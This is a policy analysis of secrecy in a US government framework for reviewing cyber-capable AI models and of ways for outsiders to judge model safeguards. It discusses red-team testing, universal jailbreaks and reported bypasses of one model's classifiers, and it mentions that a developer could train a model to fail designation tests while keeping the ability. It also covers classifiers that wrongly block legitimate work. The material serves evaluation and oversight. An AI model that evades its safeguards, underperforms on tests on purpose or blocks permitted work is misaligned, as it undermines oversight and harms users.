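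The government withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. This seems to conflict with the official's August remark about unclassified material. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government may have classified the framework afterwards. The government also invoked a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. A judge could accept some of these grounds and reject others, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November.

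Outsiders can still see from the index that 28 of the records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were already approving partners while the rules for doing so were unfinished, or at least undated. The government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the framework's legal authority.

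The White House issued a statement on 3 December after a meeting with companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact. The summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers auditors, board committees and internal controls, but not publication of the framework.

### The federal testing centre

The government also has a civilian testing centre, CAISI, which used to publish some of its results. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of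 the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The Associated Press also reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The report gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders are unlikely to notice one if the centre publishes nothing.

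The centre seems to have stopped publishing around the time of the order. In his *CAISI Letter* of 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd cited a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June and asked about reports that officials had told the centre to stop. Budd supports the NSA's role in testing, but he wanted the centre to work alongside it and to publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers. His examples included the centre's evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had exposed security weaknesses that businesses could then avoid.

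Because of the halt, outsiders may hear about the centre's work on safeguards only from the company whose model it tested. The public already knows of the centre's favourable verdict on Fable 5 only through Anthropic. A company has less reason to report an unfavourable verdict.

### Testing the case for secrecy

The White House has said that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is plausible for the benchmark. A realistic set of attack tasks might include unpatched flaws or techniques that the NSA uses, and publishing them would directly help attackers.

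The same reason for secrecy is much weaker for the threshold. OpenAI has published a description of its Critical level and many of Astra's test scores, and an attacker couldn't learn how to break into anything from either. If the NSA disclosed that a model is covered once it can exploit, say, five of 20 hardened systems, without naming the systems, attackers would learn very little.

Publishing a test's tasks can also make its results unreliable. If the tasks get into a model's training data, the model may pass by recalling the answers, and the NSA could designate a model that can't attack anything new. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability. To avoid both problems, the agencies could keep the tasks secret and publish the skills they cover, a few retired examples and the cut-off score, much as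 examiners release a syllabus and old papers.

Keeping the cut-off score from the public does little to stop developers from gaming the test. A developer who knew the score could aim to finish just below it, but the order already allows officials to share assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from gaming the test.

A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. He thinks there isn't much to hide yet, because the science of evaluating AI is so young. He also thinks the review gives the government a head start on offensive cyber capabilities and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. He concedes that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence.

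The comparison with cars is only partly useful. A crash test works just as well when everyone knows the speed and the angle, because the wall doesn't adapt, but attackers and developers adapt to safeguard tests they know about. This is a reason to keep the tasks secret, but not the results or the standard. The immaturity of the testing method is a reason for disclosure, because new and unreliable methods most need outside criticism.

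None of these reasons applies well to a seven-page document on who gets access to a model and when. A few details, such as how the government secures the model during its review, might deserve protection. The government says it is withholding the partner messages because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Attackers who knew which organisations had early access would also know whose accounts to steal. Both are reasons to withhold the partners' names, but the government could still publish the criteria for choosing them.

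### Testing the case against secrecy

The main objection is that nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy proposal published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. The order requires the director to consult other agencies, but they all belong to the same administration. It also allows officials to share assessments with researchers, but doesn't require them to.

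A mistake in judging a model's capability could easily be large. Astra failed nearly all exploit-writing tasks with its default safeguards but completed most of them in the setting for vetted defenders. If the NSA tested a similar model with default safeguards and mistook refusals for inability, it could fail to designate a very capable model. An outside reviewer who knew which safeguards had been active would probably spot the error. Without such a reviewer, the error might go unnoticed until an attack. Designating a harmless model is a less serious error because the developer can decline the review, although it may still feel pressure to accept.

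Critics also say that secrecy favours the companies that have seen the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Alina Maria Stan of The Next Web cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. The groups behind the ARI letter fear this will entrench the largest companies and give them undue influence over the rules.

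The disadvantage for open-source developers may be limited because the framework reportedly doesn't apply to their models. Few small companies are likely to build a closed model powerful enough to be covered, and one that did could ask the government whether it was. It would still have trouble planning a release around rules it hadn't read. Competitive advantage may matter more among the models' customers. A security firm that gets a covered model weeks before its rivals can find and fix flaws sooner, and a firm denied early access can't tell which criterion it failed or whether there was one. So far, though, the critics have argued from incentives and haven't offered evidence that any company has lost business.

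### Cleared assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The Defense Department would designate third-party assessors of the evaluation standards from among federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned.

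The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu models this on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise its use. She acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

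Liu considers the centres independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government. The Defense Department funds them and includes the NSA, so a centre that criticised the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own funder. A centre could still find technical errors, such as a test that confuses refusal with inability, but it would be less able to insist that the NSA had set the threshold too high. The agencies could also overrule the centre without the public knowing, unless they had to disclose disagreements.

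Under a separate part of the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital network or software company could check itself against the criteria, and journalists could ask why an organisation that seemed to meet them had been turned down.

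The public would also know that experts outside the NSA had examined the benchmark. It would not learn the threshold, a model's score or the assessors' reasoning, which could all remain classified. An unclassified summary could state whether the assessors agreed with the NSA and whether the tests ran with safeguards off. But because the benchmark measures what a model can do, outsiders would still need separate evidence that its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability.

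## Judging whether safeguards suffice without a published threshold

Outsiders who don't know how much risk a developer accepts can still estimate how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. From that estimate, they can infer roughly how much risk the developer was willing to accept when it released the model. Making the estimate requires a way to convert test results into expected harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, helped write one of the most detailed methods, published in May 2025.

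### From red-team effort to yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that has to justify releasing a dangerous model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Here the main claim is that the model, with its safeguards on, adds no more than an amount T of expected harm, where the developer chooses T.

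The method has seven steps. Its formulas concern a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but it is meant to work for other harms too. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
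2. A red team, whose members try to defeat the safeguards, gets the model to fulfil as many of the requests as it can. The developer records how many each tester completes against the time spent on evasion.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, then combines the testers' results into one curve.
4. Experts estimate the harm that novices would cause with no AI model at all.
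5. Experts estimate the harm that novices would cause with the same model and no safeguards.
6. The developer delays the attackers in step 5 by the evasion time from step 3, and recalculates the harm.
7. The developer subtracts the result of step 4 from that of step 6. What remains is the risk that the safeguarded model adds, which the developer compares with T.

Step 6 links the tests to the risk. Clymer and colleagues write it as p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q). Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day, so r/Q is the time needed for r requests on an unrestricted model. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The equation means that an attacker has the same chance of success after the same number of requests, but takes longer to reach that number.

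This invented example shows how delaying attackers reduces risk. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers, asks for ten a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Getting the answers takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 if evading safeguards adds 60 days. Suppose also that 100 people try each year, of whom 50 would continue for 30 days but only five for 90. Safeguards then reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 5 a year to 0.5. If 0.2 would have happened without any AI, the safeguarded model adds 0.3 a year, or $300 million in expected annual damage at $1 billion per attack.

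In this example, the safeguards work because most people give up before they finish. But if 20 people would persist for 90 days instead of five, the model adds 1.8 successful attacks a year, six times as many. The red team can't detect that mistake because it measures how long evasion takes, not how long criminals will keep trying.

### Measured and judged inputs

Only one of the inputs comes directly from testing the safeguards. The others depend on expert judgement to some degree.

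| Input | Where the developer gets it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, with some extrapolation | Run smaller tests on the public product |
| Success with an unrestricted model, and requests per day | Capability tests, as experts interpret them | Use pre-mitigation scores, if the developer publishes any |
| Success with no AI | Expert estimates | Ask other experts |
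| Attempts per year, and how long attackers persist | Expert estimates | Ask other experts, who can't see the developer's records of misuse |
| Damage per successful attack | Expert estimates | Use public figures on past losses |

Even the evasion time is partly a judgement. For instance, testers can't buy stolen identities to open new accounts, so experts have to adjust for illegal methods. The printed equation for risk without AI uses the success curve of the unrestricted model, which looks like a misprint.

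Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose cautious values. They assume, for example, that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. This is doubtful for cyberattacks, where a model might also let criminals attack better-defended targets than before.

They also expect safeguards to weaken after release, as more people look for ways around them. Their imaginary developer keeps testing and has a month to correct the problem if the estimated risk is heading above T. To check whether a month is enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices still needed a long time to finish their attacks.

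A cyber attacker who gets a working exploit from a few requests could use it the same day, so a fix the following month would be too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. An outsider should therefore be suspicious of a cyber safety case that relies on patching alone.

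With this method, outsiders can still ask developers to set thresholds on measured safeguard performance. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, argues that such thresholds would make release decisions transparent. For example, if a developer had committed to at least 60 days of evasion time, anyone could compare that figure with the test result, even without agreeing on the number of criminals or the cost of an attack.

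### Choosing which cyberattacks to model

A single estimate for "cyber misuse" would mix teenagers writing ransomware with intelligence agencies breaking into power grids. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) separates such cases by defining each risk model as a combination of a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. Its main example is a technical non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

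The template is for a different kind of safety case, which argues that a model couldn't do the harm even with its safeguards off. Developers would start with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For each attack, they would choose tasks that simulate it and test whether the model lets a non-expert perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. OpenAI can't use this argument for Astra, which has already exploited previously unknown flaws in hardened systems.

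The risk models are still useful for judging safeguards, but with a model as capable as Astra, the "easiest" attacks to start with are those whose requests are most likely to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest starting with malware tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with more obviously criminal ones.

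An outsider might begin by listing scenarios, such as a novice extorting a small firm, a skilled criminal exploiting a popular browser, and a state group disrupting a power grid. There are far more novices than state groups, but a state group has a much better chance of defeating the safeguards. It's better to estimate the risk from each scenario and add the results, because averaging them would hide both facts. The list will be incomplete, partly because governments keep some attack methods secret, as Goemans and colleagues point out.

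Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably, and that attaching numbers to test results would suggest more rigour than exists. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain risk model is generally better than none. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the number is for. It's risky to approve a release because an estimate came out at 0.09 and the limit was 0.1, and much safer to use numbers to find out which assumptions the release depends on.

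The best evidence for caution comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which attempts the full calculation with nine cyber risk models. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts.

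For the ransomware model, the researchers had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The humans also disagreed with each other, more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Little data is available to settle these disagreements, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, still listed how to collect expert estimates and how to validate the models among its open questions.

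### The risk threshold that a release implies

A simpler formula is enough to work backwards from a release:

R = A × q × d

R is the number of extra serious incidents a year. A is the number of people who attempt misuse, q is each person's chance of getting past the safeguards, and d is the added chance of serious harm once they do.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor like q to their own models. They left it out, which amounts to setting q at 1, because determined attackers could get past the safeguards of the time. Because d includes only what is "added", an attacker who would have succeeded anyway contributes nothing to it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly define harmful capability uplift as the increase in someone's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

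Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse a hypothetical model (A = 200), and each one who gets past the safeguards has an added 5% chance of causing a serious incident (d = 0.05). Testers make 150 independent attempts to get past the safeguards, and all fail.

If the true chance of success is q, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − q)^150, which is 5% when q is about 2% and lower when q is higher. The tests therefore support an upper limit on q of about 2% with 95% confidence, though they don't show that q is zero. R is then at most 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 extra incidents a year, or one every five years.

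If the most anyone should accept is 0.1 a year, q has to be below 1%, and testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a success. The table shows the upper limit on R for different numbers of attempts, and for ten times as many attackers.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Upper limit on q | Upper limit on R, 200 attackers | Upper limit on R, 2,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 9.5 |
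| 150 | 2% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Suppose the developer released the model after the 150 attempts. If it had no other evidence and agreed that A is 200 and d is 0.05, it was willing to release a model that might cause 0.2 extra incidents a year. A developer with a true limit of 0.1 would have kept testing. The release therefore implies a risk threshold of at least 0.2, regardless of the safety framework's wording about risks being "sufficiently minimized".

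The developer could dispute this by saying that it ran more tests, that it expects only 50 attackers, or that its monitoring would stop most of them before they did any damage. Any of these answers would give outsiders a specific claim to check. The 0.2 figure is also an upper limit, not a best guess, because 150 failed attempts are just as consistent with perfect safeguards.

A is usually the least reliable estimate. With 2,000 attackers, the same 150 test results are consistent with up to 2 extra incidents a year, and being more certain of q doesn't correct for a wrong A. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with low and high values of both A and d. If the release looks acceptable only with the low values, that's worth reporting even though nobody knows which values are right.

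Other industries publish limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

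Outsiders can't apply those figures to cyberattacks, which differ in both the harm and the number of people exposed. But they could copy the nuclear industry's use of two limits. They might propose, for example, that more than one extra incident a year is unacceptable and fewer than 0.01 is fine. Between those limits, they would ask whether the developer could reasonably have done more, a test safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". Outsiders can often argue about that without knowing the developer's threshold. If a rival already uses a cheap safeguard that the developer left out, the developer should have to explain why.

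### When attempts aren't independent

The calculation assumes that red-team attempts are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. Real attempts don't fit this assumption, mostly in ways that make 150 failed attempts less reassuring than the calculation suggests.

Testers tend to repeat themselves. Suppose ten people make 15 attempts each, all variations on their own favourite trick. If a trick that fails once will almost always fail again, the 150 attempts provide little more information than ten. Ten independent failures only put an upper bound of about 26% on q, so R could be as high as 2.6 a year instead of 0.2.

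In the formula, q is an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards over the whole effort, which may last months. Testers who count each prompt as an attempt are measuring a much smaller probability. For example, an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 50 independent tries has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hours of testing have the same problem. Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If a serious effort to find one takes 40 hours, that is about 25 attempts, which would limit the chance that an attempt succeeds to about 11%, even if all were independent. If it takes 200 hours, there were only five attempts and the limit is 45%. Outsiders can't choose between these figures without knowing how the testers divided the time.

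Testers are also not a random sample of attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up, instructions, number of rounds and tools can change the result considerably, and finding no problem doesn't show that the risk is low. But a team of experts may find jailbreaks that few criminals would, in which case the test overstates q.

Patching complicates the count further. If one of the 150 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on q rises to about 3%. The developer may then fix the weakness and report that no known jailbreak works. The fix improves the safeguards, but the developer shouldn't simply drop the success from the count and keep the 149 failures, because the success is evidence that other weaknesses exist.

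Universal jailbreaks violate the independence assumption most severely because attackers can share them. If one spreads to all 200 attackers, q is close to 1 and R is close to 10, which is 50 times the limit calculated from the tests. The 150 failures are weak evidence of how likely this is, since far more people will be searching for a universal jailbreak after release, and only one of them has to find it and publish the method.

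Evaluators need to estimate both the chance that a universal jailbreak spreads and the time the developer takes to close it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one spreads and stays open all year. That alone adds one expected incident a year, even if the safeguards are otherwise perfect. If the developer closes it within a month, the figure falls to about 0.08, provided that attackers don't rush to use it before it closes.

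A more elaborate model can include these connections. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, which link variables so that a change in one probability updates the others. An outsider could include a variable for whether a universal jailbreak is circulating, which would raise q for every attacker at once. But each link needs a probability, and many of these would have to come from expert opinion, so a network makes the assumptions clearer but not much more certain.

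### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Because absolute risk is so hard to estimate, developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. One reason is that if the same number of people would attack either of two models, A cancels out of the formula when they are compared, and the outsider only has to compare q × d.

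The most obvious baseline is the developer's previous model. Outsiders can often test both models the same way, and they have had time to see what criminals did with the old one. If the new model gives attackers no more help than the old one, and the old one caused little harm, the release is probably tolerable.

Comparing only the two models' safeguards is misleading. In OpenAI's refusal test, Astra let through about a fifth as many hostile cyber prompts as its predecessor. Even if that were a fair measure of q, the improvement would be offset if the new model made each successful attacker five times as likely to cause serious harm. A more capable model might also attract more attackers, in which case A would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

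Small increases also add up, so a rule that lets each release carry slightly more risk than the last sets no upper limit. If each release carries 20% more risk than the one before, every comparison looks modest, but the tenth release after the first carries about six times the original risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this as a "boiling frog" problem. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which rules out even a small increase.

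A fixed baseline would solve this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. An outsider can calculate both, using the first to see how far total risk has risen and the second to see how much of that rise comes from the new release.

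### Comparing with free models and rivals

Another baseline is the free models that attackers can already download. If one of them would write the same exploit, blocking the request protects almost nobody, and d is close to zero. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for models that developers release for download, but says that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it classified Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as minor.

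For a fair comparison, testers have to give the free model the same tools and as much effort as an attacker would. They can underrate it by leaving its refusals in place, since anyone who has downloaded a model can train them away. They can also overrate a free model that matches a commercial one on a short test but needs expensive hardware or fails on longer attacks. The result applies only to the tasks they tried and may be out of date within months.

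Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model described as "only 5% more dangerous than free models" could add a trivial risk or a very large one, depending on how dangerous free models are.

Comparing a model with rivals' commercial models raises another problem, because the companies can respond to each other. GovAI reports that some safety frameworks let a company reduce its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework has such a clause.

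Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 95%. The first company could weaken its safeguards to stop only 96% and truthfully say that its model was still the safer of the two, and that attackers could use the rival's model anyway. But four times as many attackers would now get past its safeguards, and they could still use the first company's model even if the rival later fixed its own. A third company could then treat 96% as the industry standard and settle for slightly less.

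No company in this example has to lie or break its own rules. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually normalise intolerable risks, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that companies might behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. Comparing a model with its rivals is a fair way to judge whether holding it back would help, but it can't show that the overall risk is acceptable.

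### Comparing attackers' costs

Comparing attack costs avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how good other models' safeguards are. The outsider compares the cost of an attack using the safeguarded model, including getting past the safeguards, with the cost without that model. If the model doesn't make the attack cheaper or faster, attackers have little reason to use it.

A few developers have already written thresholds in these terms. Jackson and colleagues cite Magic, an AI coding company, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-day flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta compared the cost of an attack with the black-market price of criminal services. OpenAI suggested in its 2023 draft framework that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity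 on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

An average cost can obscure the attackers who matter most, because some can spend far more than others. The novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could not afford to hire a team to find a jailbreak for $100,000, but a government easily could, and so could a criminal group that expected to earn more than it spent. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign in which an attacker with limited skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000.

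Sharing a jailbreak also reduces the cost to each attacker. If 200 attackers split the price of a $100,000 universal jailbreak, each pays $500, and if one of them posts it online, everyone else can use it for free. The cost of finding a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to the cost of using one. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers watch the black market and buy any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might pay. This would warn developers early, but only about jailbreaks that someone is willing to sell.

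The black-market baseline also changes. If AI makes exploits cheaper to produce, criminals will charge less for them, and a new model will look less dangerous by comparison even though attacks have become cheaper for everyone. An outsider can limit this problem by using prices from a fixed year and stating which attackers the estimate covers.

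## Testing safeguards from outside

To estimate the risk from a release, outsiders need to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They can attack the safeguards themselves or use other teams' results. Either way, someone first has to decide what the safeguards must withstand. Clymer and colleagues found that even large red-team exercises were hard to connect to real decisions.

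### The five-step plan

In February 2025, UK AISI published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a plan for developers with a template of questions to answer. The institute's summary, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, gives five steps.

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
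2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the plan.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for instance from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer collected.
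4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and share the justification with outside reviewers. AISI also sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

An outsider can do much of the third step and repeat the tests later for the fourth, but the fifth depends on the first. Suppose testers need 40 hours to get a working exploit out of a model. That's a good result if the safeguards only had to stop casual misuse, but a failure if they had to stop a criminal group with three months to work. A developer that hasn't stated its requirement can call the safeguards sufficient in both cases.

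Anthropic came close to stating a threshold for Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This specifies the attacker and the approximate time, but not what the attacker must achieve for the classifiers to count as having failed. That omission mattered when AISI tested the classifiers.

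When a developer doesn't disclose its risk threshold, outsiders can write their own requirement before they start testing and publish it with the result. For example, they might require that someone with an ordinary account, $10,000 and a month can't get a working exploit for a fully patched browser. Readers who consider the requirement too strict or too lenient can still use the result.

### Choosing the attacker and the tasks

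Testers should resemble the attacker described in the safeguard requirement. UK AISI's 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that tests of the danger from novices use prompts that reflect their inexperience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Experts tend to ask better questions, so testing with them would measure a different risk.

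For cyber, skill at hacking and skill at manipulating AI models both matter. A professional penetration tester may be poor at jailbreaking, and a teenager who is very good at it may not recognise a useful exploit, so it's worth recording both skills for each tester.

The tasks should cover several kinds of attack, because safeguards can be strong in one area and weak in another. Testers should first make each request without trying to evade the safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes models that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

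Each task also has to be within the model's ability, or a failure won't be evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic therefore built tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system, and they ranged from a few actions to long sequences. If Fable 5 couldn't complete one, the safeguards were the likely reason.

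An attacker who gets Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.6 could also do may have gained little, so the tasks are better for measuring whether the safeguards can fail than how much harm would follow. Adding a few harder tasks would help, provided that someone with access to the unrestricted model confirms that the model can do them. Testers should also develop their jailbreaks on one set of tasks and score them on another, since a method tuned to 20 particular tasks may look more universal than it is.

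### Defining success and fixing the budget

Testers and developers can disagree after a test about whether a jailbreak worked. One researcher gave Anthropic examples of apparent bypasses of Fable 5. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. A tester could attribute an answer to the wrong model if, for example, the system fell back to Opus 4.8. The two sides may also have defined success differently, and they could have agreed on a definition beforehand.

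A test of safeguards should define success specifically. For example, success could mean that the model writes an exploit that runs on the target machine in at least three of five attempts, which is much harder to dispute than "harmful output". The definition should also say how much help testers may bring. In a bug bounty on Anthropic's safeguards, participants could use other AI models, but the model under test had to do all the key intellectual work.

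Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The rating combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Assessors can raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

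The same output can therefore receive different ratings at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today rates 0, because every scanner already detects it. Outsiders who use the scale should record which existing tools they compared the jailbreak with, and when. Anthropic has an interest in low ratings for its own products, and the comparison with existing tools leaves the most room for judgement.

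Testers also need to set their budget in advance, because if they can stop whenever they like, they may stop at a convenient result. In 2024, AISI described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Adding manual work and new attack strategies takes one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Testers move to the next level when a result is worrying.

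A clean result from the least intensive tests isn't a strong reason to stop testing a safeguard. AISI acknowledges that nobody knows how well quick tests predict the results of slower ones, and an automated attack may miss what a skilled person would find. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the limit on agents' computing power changed their measured capability, and the same may well apply to automated attackers. A useful report gives the person-hours, elapsed days, computing budget and number of accounts instead of a single figure for "hours of testing".

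### Checking the answers that get through

A jailbreak can make a model comply but also make its answers worse, so an answer that looks dangerous may not work. If the model has written an exploit, testers can run it in a sealed test environment. They can also give the same task to a similar model without safeguards and compare the results.

AISI reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. So a determined attacker who evades the safeguards may not get much worse information. But some of AISI's published figures measure only whether the model complied, and AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

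Testers also need to log which model answered. Anthropic's apps automatically fall back to Opus 4.8 when a request is flagged, but the standard API blocks flagged requests unless the developer adds a fallback. A tester using the app could therefore count answers from Opus 4.8 as bypasses of Fable 5, but would record refusals when running the same test through the API without a fallback.

### Measuring wrongly blocked work

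Evaluators also need to measure what share of legitimate requests the safeguards block. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that developers measure this rate on shared benchmarks and publish it, so that outsiders can compare companies. The report's recommendations are for biology, but this recommendation would work equally well for cyber.

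Even a small false positive rate affects many people, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a company handles 100,000 coding sessions a day and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block about 2,000 legitimate sessions, or about 20 for every attack it stops.

For Fable 5, outsiders can start a test set from Anthropic's published list of benign uses, such as analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Any block on these counts as an error, and a high block rate suggests a crude classifier. It's best to report low-risk dual-use requests separately, because Anthropic blocks many of them on purpose. At launch, Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage first to release Fable 5 sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

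### Testing bans and monitoring

Most published tests measure whether a model gives a harmful answer. They provide little evidence of whether the company would notice the attacker, ban the account or recognise the same person on a new one. GovAI's report on biology finds that current evaluations focus on safeguards around the model and leave out parts of the system, including access controls and monitoring after release.

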